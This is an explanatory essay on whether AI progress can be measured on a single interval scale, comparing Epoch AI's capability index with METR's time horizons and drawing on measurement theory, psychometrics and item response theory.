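# Measuring AI progress: one capability scale or many specific tasks

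## What kinds of numbers measure AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving AI models tasks, scoring the results and comparing newer models with older ones. People use the scores to answer questions about how fast AI is improving, whether progress is speeding up and how big a step a new model is. These questions are about capability, meaning what an AI system can do, rather than its score on any one test. Answering them with a number requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability, as equal distances on a thermometer represent equal changes in temperature. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has such a scale. The two best-known candidates cover the same few years but produce graphs with very different shapes.

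Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score inferred from results on 41 tests. Among ordinary language models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In each period the best score has risen in a straight line, gaining about the same number of points every year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

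The other graph comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Doubling at a regular interval is exponential growth, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. With hours on the vertical axis, the graph is nearly flat for years and then rises steeply.

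Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the two pictures differ. Anthropic released the first in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. On Epoch's index, the newer model gained 5 points, from 150 to 155, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. On METR's measure, the time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That increase in hours is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), but a steadily doubling quantity will eventually produce steps like this, however well METR measures it.

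The two graphs mostly match on which models are better and when they arrived. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of the time horizon. But the graphs differ in how far apart they place the models, so it is unclear which one shows how fast AI is improving.

The answer matters because people read both graphs for their shape. As foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and various experts use it to forecast what AI will be able to do. Extending the curve is a sensible way to forecast if its slope reflects AI progress itself, but much less useful if the slope comes from the choice of units.

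### Benchmarks, saturation and the frontier

Both graphs start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. FrontierMath, for example, began as 300 hard mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, seems right to call the typical benchmark a grab-bag of tasks with a rule for adding up the results.

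A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If one model gets 98% and another 99%, the second may be slightly better or far better, and the benchmark has no harder questions to distinguish the two cases. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a model that scores zero may be close to its first success or far from it. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a graph of them flattens as models approach the top, whether or not their progress has slowed.

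METR ran into this problem in 2026. Its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the set was nearly saturated even after METR added longer ones. This is a large part of why the interval around Opus 4.6 is so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the tasks barely distinguished between levels of capability in that range. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

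Epoch built its index largely to get around saturation, which occurs when every current model passes a benchmark, so the benchmark can no longer rank them. Epoch can join an old benchmark that still ranks the models of 2023 with a newer one that was too hard for all of those models but can rank current ones. This puts both generations on one scale, provided enough models have been tested on both benchmarks.

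The frontier is the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date. Most claims about the pace of AI are about the frontier, but most new models do not raise it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out six days after Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and scored 150 on the ECI, below Gemini 3 Pro's 153. The frontier never falls, and the dates on which it rises depend on when companies choose to release models.

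### Order, distance and multiples

The usual terms for kinds of measurement come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946). He sorted scales by how much one can conclude from their numbers.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The standard example is positions in a race, which are the same whether the winner finished a stride ahead or half a lap ahead. Survey answers have the same weakness. Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *On Measurement Scales* that nobody knows whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral".

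On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention (in Celsius, the freezing point of water), so multiples have no meaning. A day at 90 degrees Fahrenheit looks twice as warm as a day at 45, but in Celsius the same days are at 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, which makes the first look more than four times as warm. An encyclopedia article, *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, makes the general point that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

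A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero. Time in seconds is an example, since zero seconds means no time. A 20-second race lasts twice as long as a 10-second race, and the ratio is the same in minutes or hours.

What separates a ranking from a real ruler is how much relabelling it can stand. An order-preserving transformation is any relabelling that keeps the order of the values but may stretch or compress the gaps between them. Take three imaginary models and relabel their scores with Epoch's rough exchange rate, under which 5 points of the index go with one doubling of the time horizon:

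| Model | Before (index points) | After (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 3 |
| B | 155 | 6 |
| C | 160 | 12 |

C beats B and B beats A in both columns, but the relabelling changes the gaps between them. The step from B to C was the same size as the step from A to B, and now it is twice the size. The mean of the three scores was equal to B's score, and now it is 7 hours, an hour above B. The median, or middle value, is B's score in both columns. Accordingly, Stevens's classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, allows the median on ordinal scales but allows the mean only on interval scales and better.

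If all anyone knows about the three models is their order, the two columns are equally valid. Two people who agree about the models could then report steady progress or an explosion, depending on whether they prefer the left column or the right.

Stevens classified raw test scores as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals, and standard scores, which are raw scores rescaled by their spread, as interval, with a question mark. Statisticians have disputed his scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object in particular to its use as a guide in designing statistical software, and complain that its users ignore decades of work in data analysis. These objections are a reason not to treat the scheme as a rulebook for what one may calculate, but they do not justify a claim that is true in one column of the table above and false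 in the other.

### The scale behind each common claim

Everyday claims about AI differ in how strong a scale they presuppose.

| Claim | Weakest scale that will do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better than B" | Ordinal | Only order matters |
| "B is four months behind A" | Ordinal, plus a calendar | The distance is in time, which has its own units |
| "This step was bigger than the last" | Interval | It compares two distances |
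| "Progress is accelerating" | Interval | It compares the distances that models covered in equal times |
| "We are halfway there" | Interval, plus a known end point | It divides a distance |
| "Ten times better" | Ratio | A multiple has no meaning without a true zero |

Epoch AI reports the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models in both months and index points. It finds that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Calculating this kind of lag means finding the date when a closed model first reached the open model's current score. Any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves that date unchanged, so the four-month figure would hold even if the index only ranked the models. Epoch also gives the gap as 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This compares distances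 at two places on the scale, so it holds only if a point is worth the same in both.

Claims of acceleration depend on the same condition. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. This claim needs only an interval scale, not a true zero, because it compares two differences. Similarly, if a kettle warms twice as fast this minute as it did last minute, that is true in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the claim does require an ECI point to represent the same amount of capability in 2023 as in 2026. Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of unit. For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months is accelerating if measured in hours, but growing at a constant rate if measured in doublings.

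Multiples are the hardest claims to support and among the most common in the press. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR had found that the time horizon, measured in hours, doubled. Hours have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that they doubled, but "twice as good" also assumes that goodness grows in proportion to hours, which METR's measurements do not establish. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* stays closer to the evidence because it specifies that models are improving about tenfold a year on METR's benchmark.

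Even the order in which two models rank can depend on which tasks are measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also leads on mathematics, but on software engineering benchmarks alone it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### A better scale, or no general scale

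Researchers have responded to this in two ways. One is to build a better single scale. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In Stevens's terms, Epoch is claiming an interval scale, and it acknowledges that the zero is arbitrary. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index is attractive because it can track trends over longer spans of time, which the announcement post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists among its main features.

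*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, argues that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remains unclear and proposes a scale based on human working time, a unit people already understand. Lizka distrusts the vertical axis of most benchmark graphs but is less worried about the time horizon's because its units are natural.

The other response is to drop the general claim and argue from specific tasks. Lizka advises readers to resist turning everything into a single number. They can instead track milestones ("can a model do this yet?") and compare a new model's output with an older model's to see how much better it is. Checking a milestone doesn't require a scale, only a clear description of the task and an honest check of whether the model did it.

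Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and also tests models on specific tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's daily business. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An employer could not have learned this from the models' index scores.

Researchers can change the tasks and keep the scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam objects that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real ones, but the comparison is still in hours and gives a single figure for each company.

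Relying only on results from specific tasks makes overall progress harder to judge. Hong's result covers six models and one employer's work in late 2026. A manager at Epoch can act on it directly, but a minister who wants to know whether AI is improving faster than it was two years ago would need many such results, from different years and different kinds of work, and a way to weigh them against one another.

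## The argument that capability has no interval scale

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, and many readers treat METR's hours as linear too. The fullest case against both readings appeared in August 2026. According to this argument, newer models are better than older ones, but current scores don't show how much better.

1. Claims about the pace of progress need an interval scale.
2. Two links connect a score to capability. One runs from the score to the ability that the test samples. The other runs from that ability to what people care about, such as useful work or the power to do harm.
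3. Loose links are enough to preserve order. If a higher score usually goes with more of the tested ability, and more of that ability usually goes with more of what people care about, the model with the higher score is probably better.
4. Only links that hold almost like physical laws preserve distances.
5. No measure of AI has two links of that kind.
6. So AI scores can rank models, but they can't show whether one step was bigger than another or whether progress is accelerating.

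When an airline weighs a suitcase, the reading is proportional to the weight, and weight is what the airline charges for. A typing test's score is also proportional to what it measures, since someone who types 80 words a minute is twice as fast as someone who types 40. But an employer looking for a secretary can't conclude that the faster typist would be twice as good at the job.

With AI, the relationship between a test score and what people care about could have almost any shape. A taxi company has no use for a driving system that crashes on one trip in a hundred, so nearly all the value comes from the last 1% of the score. A model that finds a useful drug once in a hundred attempts might be worth a fortune, in which case most of the value comes from the first 1%.

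Premise 3 needs a small correction. The scores rank the models correctly if both links strictly preserve order. But if the links are only positive correlations, the score is guaranteed to correlate positively with the final goal only when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, for instance when both are above 0.71. This is probably not a serious worry for general claims about AI, since models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on most others. The dispute is mainly about premise 5.

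Lizka had made a similar argument in February 2026, describing a benchmark as a warped projection of some capability. The scale is stretched at difficulty levels where the designer includes many problems and compressed where there are few. On FrontierMath's 300 problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a real advance in mathematical ability, or one new skill that happened to solve 60 similar problems, and researchers have to look at the problems themselves to find out which. She also doesn't expect the warping to cancel out when researchers combine many benchmarks, because the benchmarks are not independent, and twenty that show the same trend might amount to three data points.

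Lizka, who says she has no real background in statistics, makes exceptions for the profits that AI agents earn, the time that people save by using AI, and time horizons. These all estimate real quantities, so they are more closely tied to what people care about. Other scores have units specific to the activity, such as Elo ratings, which rate players by their wins and losses. They measure performance in the game precisely but are of little use for measuring anything else. She is more cautious about broad sets of tasks, even carefully sampled ones, but thinks a few may turn out to provide decent scales.

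### What survives relabelling

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens chose his permitted statistics by whether they remain valid after a legitimate relabelling of the scale. The same test works for claims about AI. Suppose a model's published score is S = f(C), where C is its true capability and f is an unknown increasing function. If a claim has the same truth value for every such f, it does not need an interval scale.

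Rankings pass the test, because f(C) is higher for one model than for another exactly when C is. The date on which a developer reaches a level also passes if a particular model defines the level, because the developer reaches GPT-4's value of f(C) on the same day as GPT-4's value of C. Differences between such dates therefore pass too. These include lags, such as Epoch's four months for open models, and the time a developer takes to get from one model's level to another's. If one company needed 12 months to go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another needed 18, no relabelling changes either figure.

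Speeds take more work. By the chain rule, a developer's score rises at the rate

dS/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt.

Here f′(C) is the number of points that a small unit of capability earns at level C. Nobody knows it, so nobody can work back from points per year to capability per year. But if developers A and B both pass through level C, even years apart, f′(C) is the same for both. Dividing one speed by the other removes it:

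(dS/dt for A) ÷ (dS/dt for B) = (dC/dt for A) ÷ (dC/dt for B).

Suppose developer A passes 100 points while gaining 10 points a year, and developer B later passes 100 while gaining 5. If someone squares all the scores, their speeds at that level become 2,000 and 1,000 points a year, so A is still twice as fast. The ratio stays the same under any rescaling that is smooth and never flat. Lizka makes this point informally when she notes that ratios can cancel out "sketchy units". The units may not cancel if the developers are at different levels, so comparing the leader's and the follower's points per year on the same date is unreliable.

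The follower's lag shrinks from one level to the next exactly when the follower moves between those levels faster than the leader did. A benchmark's ceiling can distort measures of both lag and speed, since a follower will seem to catch up once the leader has no questions left to get right.

### Why acceleration does not survive

Take any series of record scores that keeps rising, and replace each score with the date on which a model first reached it. Higher scores have later dates, so this relabelling preserves order. Progress on the new scale is a perfectly straight line, at one year per year. Relabelling the dates in turn can bend the line either way, as with these four imaginary record-setting models:

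| Model | Year | Original score | Straight line | Doubling | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2024 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| R | 2025 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 75 |
| S | 2026 | 80 | 4 | 8 | 87.5 |

Order alone can't choose between these columns, so "progress is accelerating" is neither true nor false of the four models.

Because the frontier passes each level only once, relabelling can stretch one part of the scale without changing the rest. Developers behind the frontier offer a partial check. If they now get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in half the time the leaders took, they are progressing twice as fast over that range on any scale. But followers can copy the leaders' methods, and their pace is no evidence about levels that only the leaders have reached.

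### How a scale earns equal distances

Stevens proposed a test: if a scale still serves its purpose after every value is squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale. A leaderboard meant to show which model is best would work just as well with its scores squared. Stevens also required an interval scale to have a procedure for establishing that two intervals are equal.

Length has such a procedure. One can lay identical rods end to end and count them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the result a standard sequence, like the centimetre marks on a ruler. The nineteenth-century physicist Gustav Fechner tried to do the same for sensation by taking the smallest difference in a stimulus that a person can notice as his unit and counting how many fitted between two stimuli. Luce and Suppes point out that he never showed these steps were equal. Anyone who treats index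 points as equal amounts of capability because they are one point each makes the same assumption.

Most mental abilities can't be laid end to end. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found another way to establish equal intervals, which they called additive conjoint measurement. It applies when two factors jointly produce a result, such as a model's ability and a task's difficulty. It needs only the order of the results. Imagine three models with these success rates on two tasks:

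| Model | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 80% |

B does as well on the hard task as A does on the easy one, so the step from A to B exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. C does as well on the hard task as B does on the easy one, so the step from B to C makes up for the same extra difficulty. The two steps are equal when measured against that difference in difficulty, although the first raises the score on the easy task by 30 percentage points and the second by 15.

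This works only if other pairs of tasks give consistent answers, and the data can show that they don't. The models must rank in the same order on every task. They must also satisfy double cancellation, a condition on any three models A, B and C and any three tasks. If A on task 2 does at least as well as B on task 1, and B on task 3 does at least as well as C on task 2, then A on task 3 must do at least as well as C on task 1. This follows if results are sums of ability and easiness, because adding the first two inequalities gives the third. When these and some more technical conditions hold, ability and difficulty can both be measured on interval scales with a common unit.

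AI models can violate even the requirement about order. Lizka cites rough results for two versions of Gemini 3 on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%. One reversal in rough figures could be noise, but frequent reversals would rule out a single additive scale for those tasks.

Even if capability passed every conjoint test, the results would not determine whether steady progress should be drawn as a straight line or an exponential curve. Luce and Narens (1983) note that a structure of this kind can be represented with factors that multiply or, by taking logarithms, with factors that add. The two representations are equally satisfactory, and physics uses the multiplying one by convention. The tests could still establish a change of pace. If models began to cover twice as many equal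 steps a year, the straight line would become twice as steep and the exponential would start doubling twice as often.

### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Psychologists have had this dispute about human abilities for decades. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, the psychologist Joel Michell (2004) defines measuring something as estimating the ratio between an amount of it and a unit. On this view, an attribute can be measured only if it comes in amounts, and whether it does is a question of fact. Michell argues that psychometricians, who build tests of ability and personality, assume that it does and move on to the statistics. Narens (1981) makes the related point that choosing a type of scale for a variable implicitly makes an empirical assumption about it.

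One reply is that the test exists and some scales pass it. Wright (1997), in *Fundamental Measurement*, argues that the Rasch model, a simple statistical model of test answers, is a form of conjoint measurement, so data that fit it yield an interval scale. Wright also describes a way to add two people's abilities. They work separately on the same question until both get it right or both get it wrong, and under the model their joint ability relative to the question is the sum of their separate abilities relative to it. This answers Michell where the model fits, but it covers only the link from the score to the tested ability, not how that ability relates to anything else.

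Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey because, they say, its practitioners have never supplied axioms, meaning conditions that data could fail to meet. But they reject the conclusion, which some physicists had reached by the 1940s, that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Those physicists were right that methods designed for length and weight mostly don't suit the mind, but other methods exist.

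According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma responded to the charge in 2012 by noting that taking it seriously would require major changes in psychology. That is a reason to expect resistance, but it doesn't show that the charge is wrong. Michell (1997) had already insisted that doubts raised on principle remain until someone answers them on principle.

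AI evaluation researchers have barely begun this debate. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) complains that they rarely engage with measurement theory. Perrier proposes to start from the relation "at least as capable as" and ask which conditions it satisfies, since those conditions determine what kind of scale is possible.

### A precedent from schools

Research on pupils shows that the choice of scale can reverse a finding. Fryer and Levitt reported in *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade* that Black children in the United States fell further behind over the first four years of school, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) a year. The finding matters for policy because a gap that grows at school suggests different causes from one that children bring with them.

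Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked what happens to such findings if test scores only rank students. They applied order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two large American surveys. In one survey, plausible transformations turned the growth of the gap into a decline. In the other, they greatly reduced that growth during the early school years.

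For example, suppose two groups of pupils typically score 20 and 30 when they start school and 60 and 75 three years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15. On a logarithmic scale, which turns equal ratios into equal distances, it has shrunk by almost half, because 30 is 50% more than 20 and 75 is only 25% more than 60. Both scales rank the pupils in the same order. Expressing the gap in standard deviations doesn't remove the problem, because changing the scale also changes the spread of scores.

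In a follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang report that if every order-preserving scale is allowed, the data don't even show whether the gap grows or shrinks. It could start small and shrink, or be absent at first and grow later. To narrow the range of possible results, they replaced each test score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. On this scale the gap seemed to grow rapidly in the early years, but after they corrected for errors in the test scores, it was large and roughly constant.

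This method ties test scores directly to years of education, a unit that people already care about. It is slow, because the researchers needed to know how much schooling the pupils eventually completed. An equivalent for AI would tie scores to something like the value of the work that models go on to do, and the models would be out of date by the time anyone knew that value.

Joining tests across school years causes further trouble. Seven-year-olds and twelve-year-olds can't usefully take the same test, so psychometricians link easier and harder tests through shared questions or pupils, a method called vertical scaling. The differences between pupils widen with age under some versions of this method and narrow under others, and there is little evidence about which is right. Epoch does something similar when it connects the benchmarks of 2023 to those of 2026.

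### Replies to the argument

People can compare some gaps in capability without a formal scale. Almost anyone who has used the models would agree that the step from GPT-2, which struggled to keep a story coherent, to GPT-5 was bigger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Such judgments rule out the more extreme relabellings of the scale, so capability is not purely ordinal. Enough consistent comparisons of gaps, including small ones, would in principle amount to an interval scale. But people's judgments are least reliable when the gaps are similar in size, and most arguments about acceleration concern such gaps. On an early version of Epoch's index, for example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive.

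A second defence is that ordinary statistical methods still work when a scale's intervals are somewhat uneven. Stevens conceded that calculating means from ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and saw no good purpose in banning it. Epoch's index partly supports this defence. Its scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so someone who only wants to know whether better models also do better at some other task will get much the same answer from either.

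This tolerance doesn't extend to claims of acceleration. Suppose that capability rises steadily from 0 to 100 over four years, and that a scale warps it by raising each value to the power of 1.5 and rescaling the results to end at 100. The warped scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but they rise by 35 points in the first two years and 65 in the next two, so steady progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.8. Epoch reports a speed-up of about that size between two periods of the same length. A high correlation between two scales is therefore no evidence that they show the same acceleration, though the example doesn't show that Epoch is wrong.

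The history of temperature gives the most hope for a general scale. Stevens wrote that people mark off equal intervals of temperature by equal volumes of expansion, but the result depends on the liquid. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between. Mercury also freezes in extreme cold and alcohol boils at moderate heat, so neither covers the whole range. Scientists had no true scale to check them against. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how they repeatedly used their instruments and their theory to correct each other, until they had a scale that did not rely on any one liquid. Chang's account also covers how a concept extends to new domains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explain. AI researchers face that problem whenever a benchmark saturates and they have to decide whether a harder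 one measures the same thing.

This history is a good reason not to assume that premise 5 will always hold. Researchers can also test AI models in ways they can't test people, by resetting them, repeating a question thousands of times or removing parts of them. But the early thermometers disagreed only slightly, while one leading measure of AI rises in a straight line and the other exponentially. AI also has no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, which anyone could reproduce.

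The two AI measures disagree less if METR's hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale, since 5 points on Epoch's index then match roughly one doubling of hours wherever the exchange rate holds. This agreement is less encouraging than it would be between two thermometers with different liquids, because the AI measures are less independent. Both test many of the same models, draw heavily on software and reasoning tasks, and use the same kind of curve to turn results into a scale.

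## How benchmark scores are turned into one capability index

The curve that Epoch and METR both use to turn results into a scale comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. If one student gets 60% on a hard test and another gets 70% on an easy one, you can't tell who is better without knowing how much harder the first test was. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using only the results. Epoch treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions.

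### A table with gaps

A capability index starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, up to November 2025. About four in five cells were empty, even after they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch produced some of the scores itself, testing each model in the same way, and took the rest from outside sources, whose methods vary.

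Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an earlier version, and 264 models with an index score. Most cells in the score table are still empty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an outside reconstruction that adds more benchmarks, human test-takers and a separate row for each of a model's reasoning-effort settings. Only 6% of its cells had a score.

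Scores on different benchmarks can be compared because some models have been tested on several of them. For example, Epoch AI records that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. Because the same model took both tests, the difference is evidence that FrontierMath is harder. GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, which suggests that it is weaker than GPT-5 mini and would also do worse in the contest.

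### The formula

For each model and benchmark, the method predicts a score:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it is the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

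The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 80% means odds of 4. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(odds) = α × (C − D),

so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by e^α, wherever the model starts.

To show what the slope does, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles:

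| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

One extra point on the capability index raises a model's odds of passing a task by 8% on WeirdML and by 23% on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard typically have steep slopes, because models go from failing most of the tasks to passing most of them over a short range of the index.

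A steep benchmark separates models well near its difficulty level and poorly elsewhere. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains how a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise determine how precisely one score places a model on the index. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 index points. Around 95%, an extra percentage point corresponds to about one index point, so the same scoring error shifts the model's estimated position about five times as far.

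Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve because it is close to the simplest assumption they could think of, which is that a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. They expected the corners where the line meets those limits to be smooth in practice, which gives the S shape. For multiple-choice tests, the bottom of the curve has to be raised, since random guessing earns about 25% when there are four options.

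Item response theory normally works with individual questions, which a test-taker gets either right or wrong. Epoch uses each benchmark's average score instead, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that applying a one-question curve to an average requires simplifying assumptions. For instance, if half of a benchmark's questions are easy and the other half are extremely hard, the average will climb to 50%, stay there while models improve, and then climb again, a shape that no single S-curve has.

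### Estimating everything at once

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its log-odds are about 1 and −1, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. Now suppose model E was tested only on the first benchmark and model F only on the second, and both scored 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so F is 2 units more capable than E, even though they have no benchmark in common.

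Real scores never agree this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values, which took a few seconds. The model has 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed two of these 255 values by convention and estimated the other 253 from 1,324 scores.

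In November 2026, Epoch moved the index from least squares, which gives one best value for each unknown, to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of values and how plausible each one is. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets Epoch compare models directly. The formula is the same. Epoch starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and lets each benchmark have its own amount of noise, which shrinks towards the ends of the score range. Epoch assumes 60% as much noise at an expected score of 90% as at 50%. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

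Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values as the score, with a 90% interval around it. It puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and the later o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals don't overlap, so o3 is very probably ahead. But Epoch calculates each interval by assuming the logistic curve is correct, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about the curve itself.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

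The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The same is true of item response theory in general, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

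Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which is mostly a cosmetic change. Rescaling the paper's values to these anchors turns GPT-4's 1.60 into 125, one point below its current score. As a side effect, the two anchor models have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

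*BRIDGE* (2026) points out that numbers of this kind have no meaning on their own, and gives them meaning by linking a task's difficulty to the time people need to complete it. The ECI is an interval scale for anyone who accepts the logistic curve, so the case for treating equal distances on it as equal differences in capability depends on the reasons for choosing that curve.

### How the link function sets the distances

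Imagine three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. How much bigger was the second step than the first? The answer depends on the link function:

| Link function | What it assumes | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Capability multiplies the odds of success | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Linear | The score rises in proportion to capability | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.65 |
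| Complementary log-log | One success among many tries is enough | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | One error among many chances is fatal | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

The units differ between rows, so only the values in the last column can be compared. The third link would suit a search for a useful drug, where one hit is enough and the expected number of hits grows exponentially with capability. The fourth would suit a long programming task that a single serious mistake ruins, if the expected number of such mistakes shrinks exponentially as capability grows. Both sets of assumptions are plausible for some AI benchmarks, and neither leads to the logistic curve.

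Data can sometimes settle the choice of link function. Chess ratings once used a link based on the normal distribution, but switched to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Upsets were informative because the two curves differ most in their tails.

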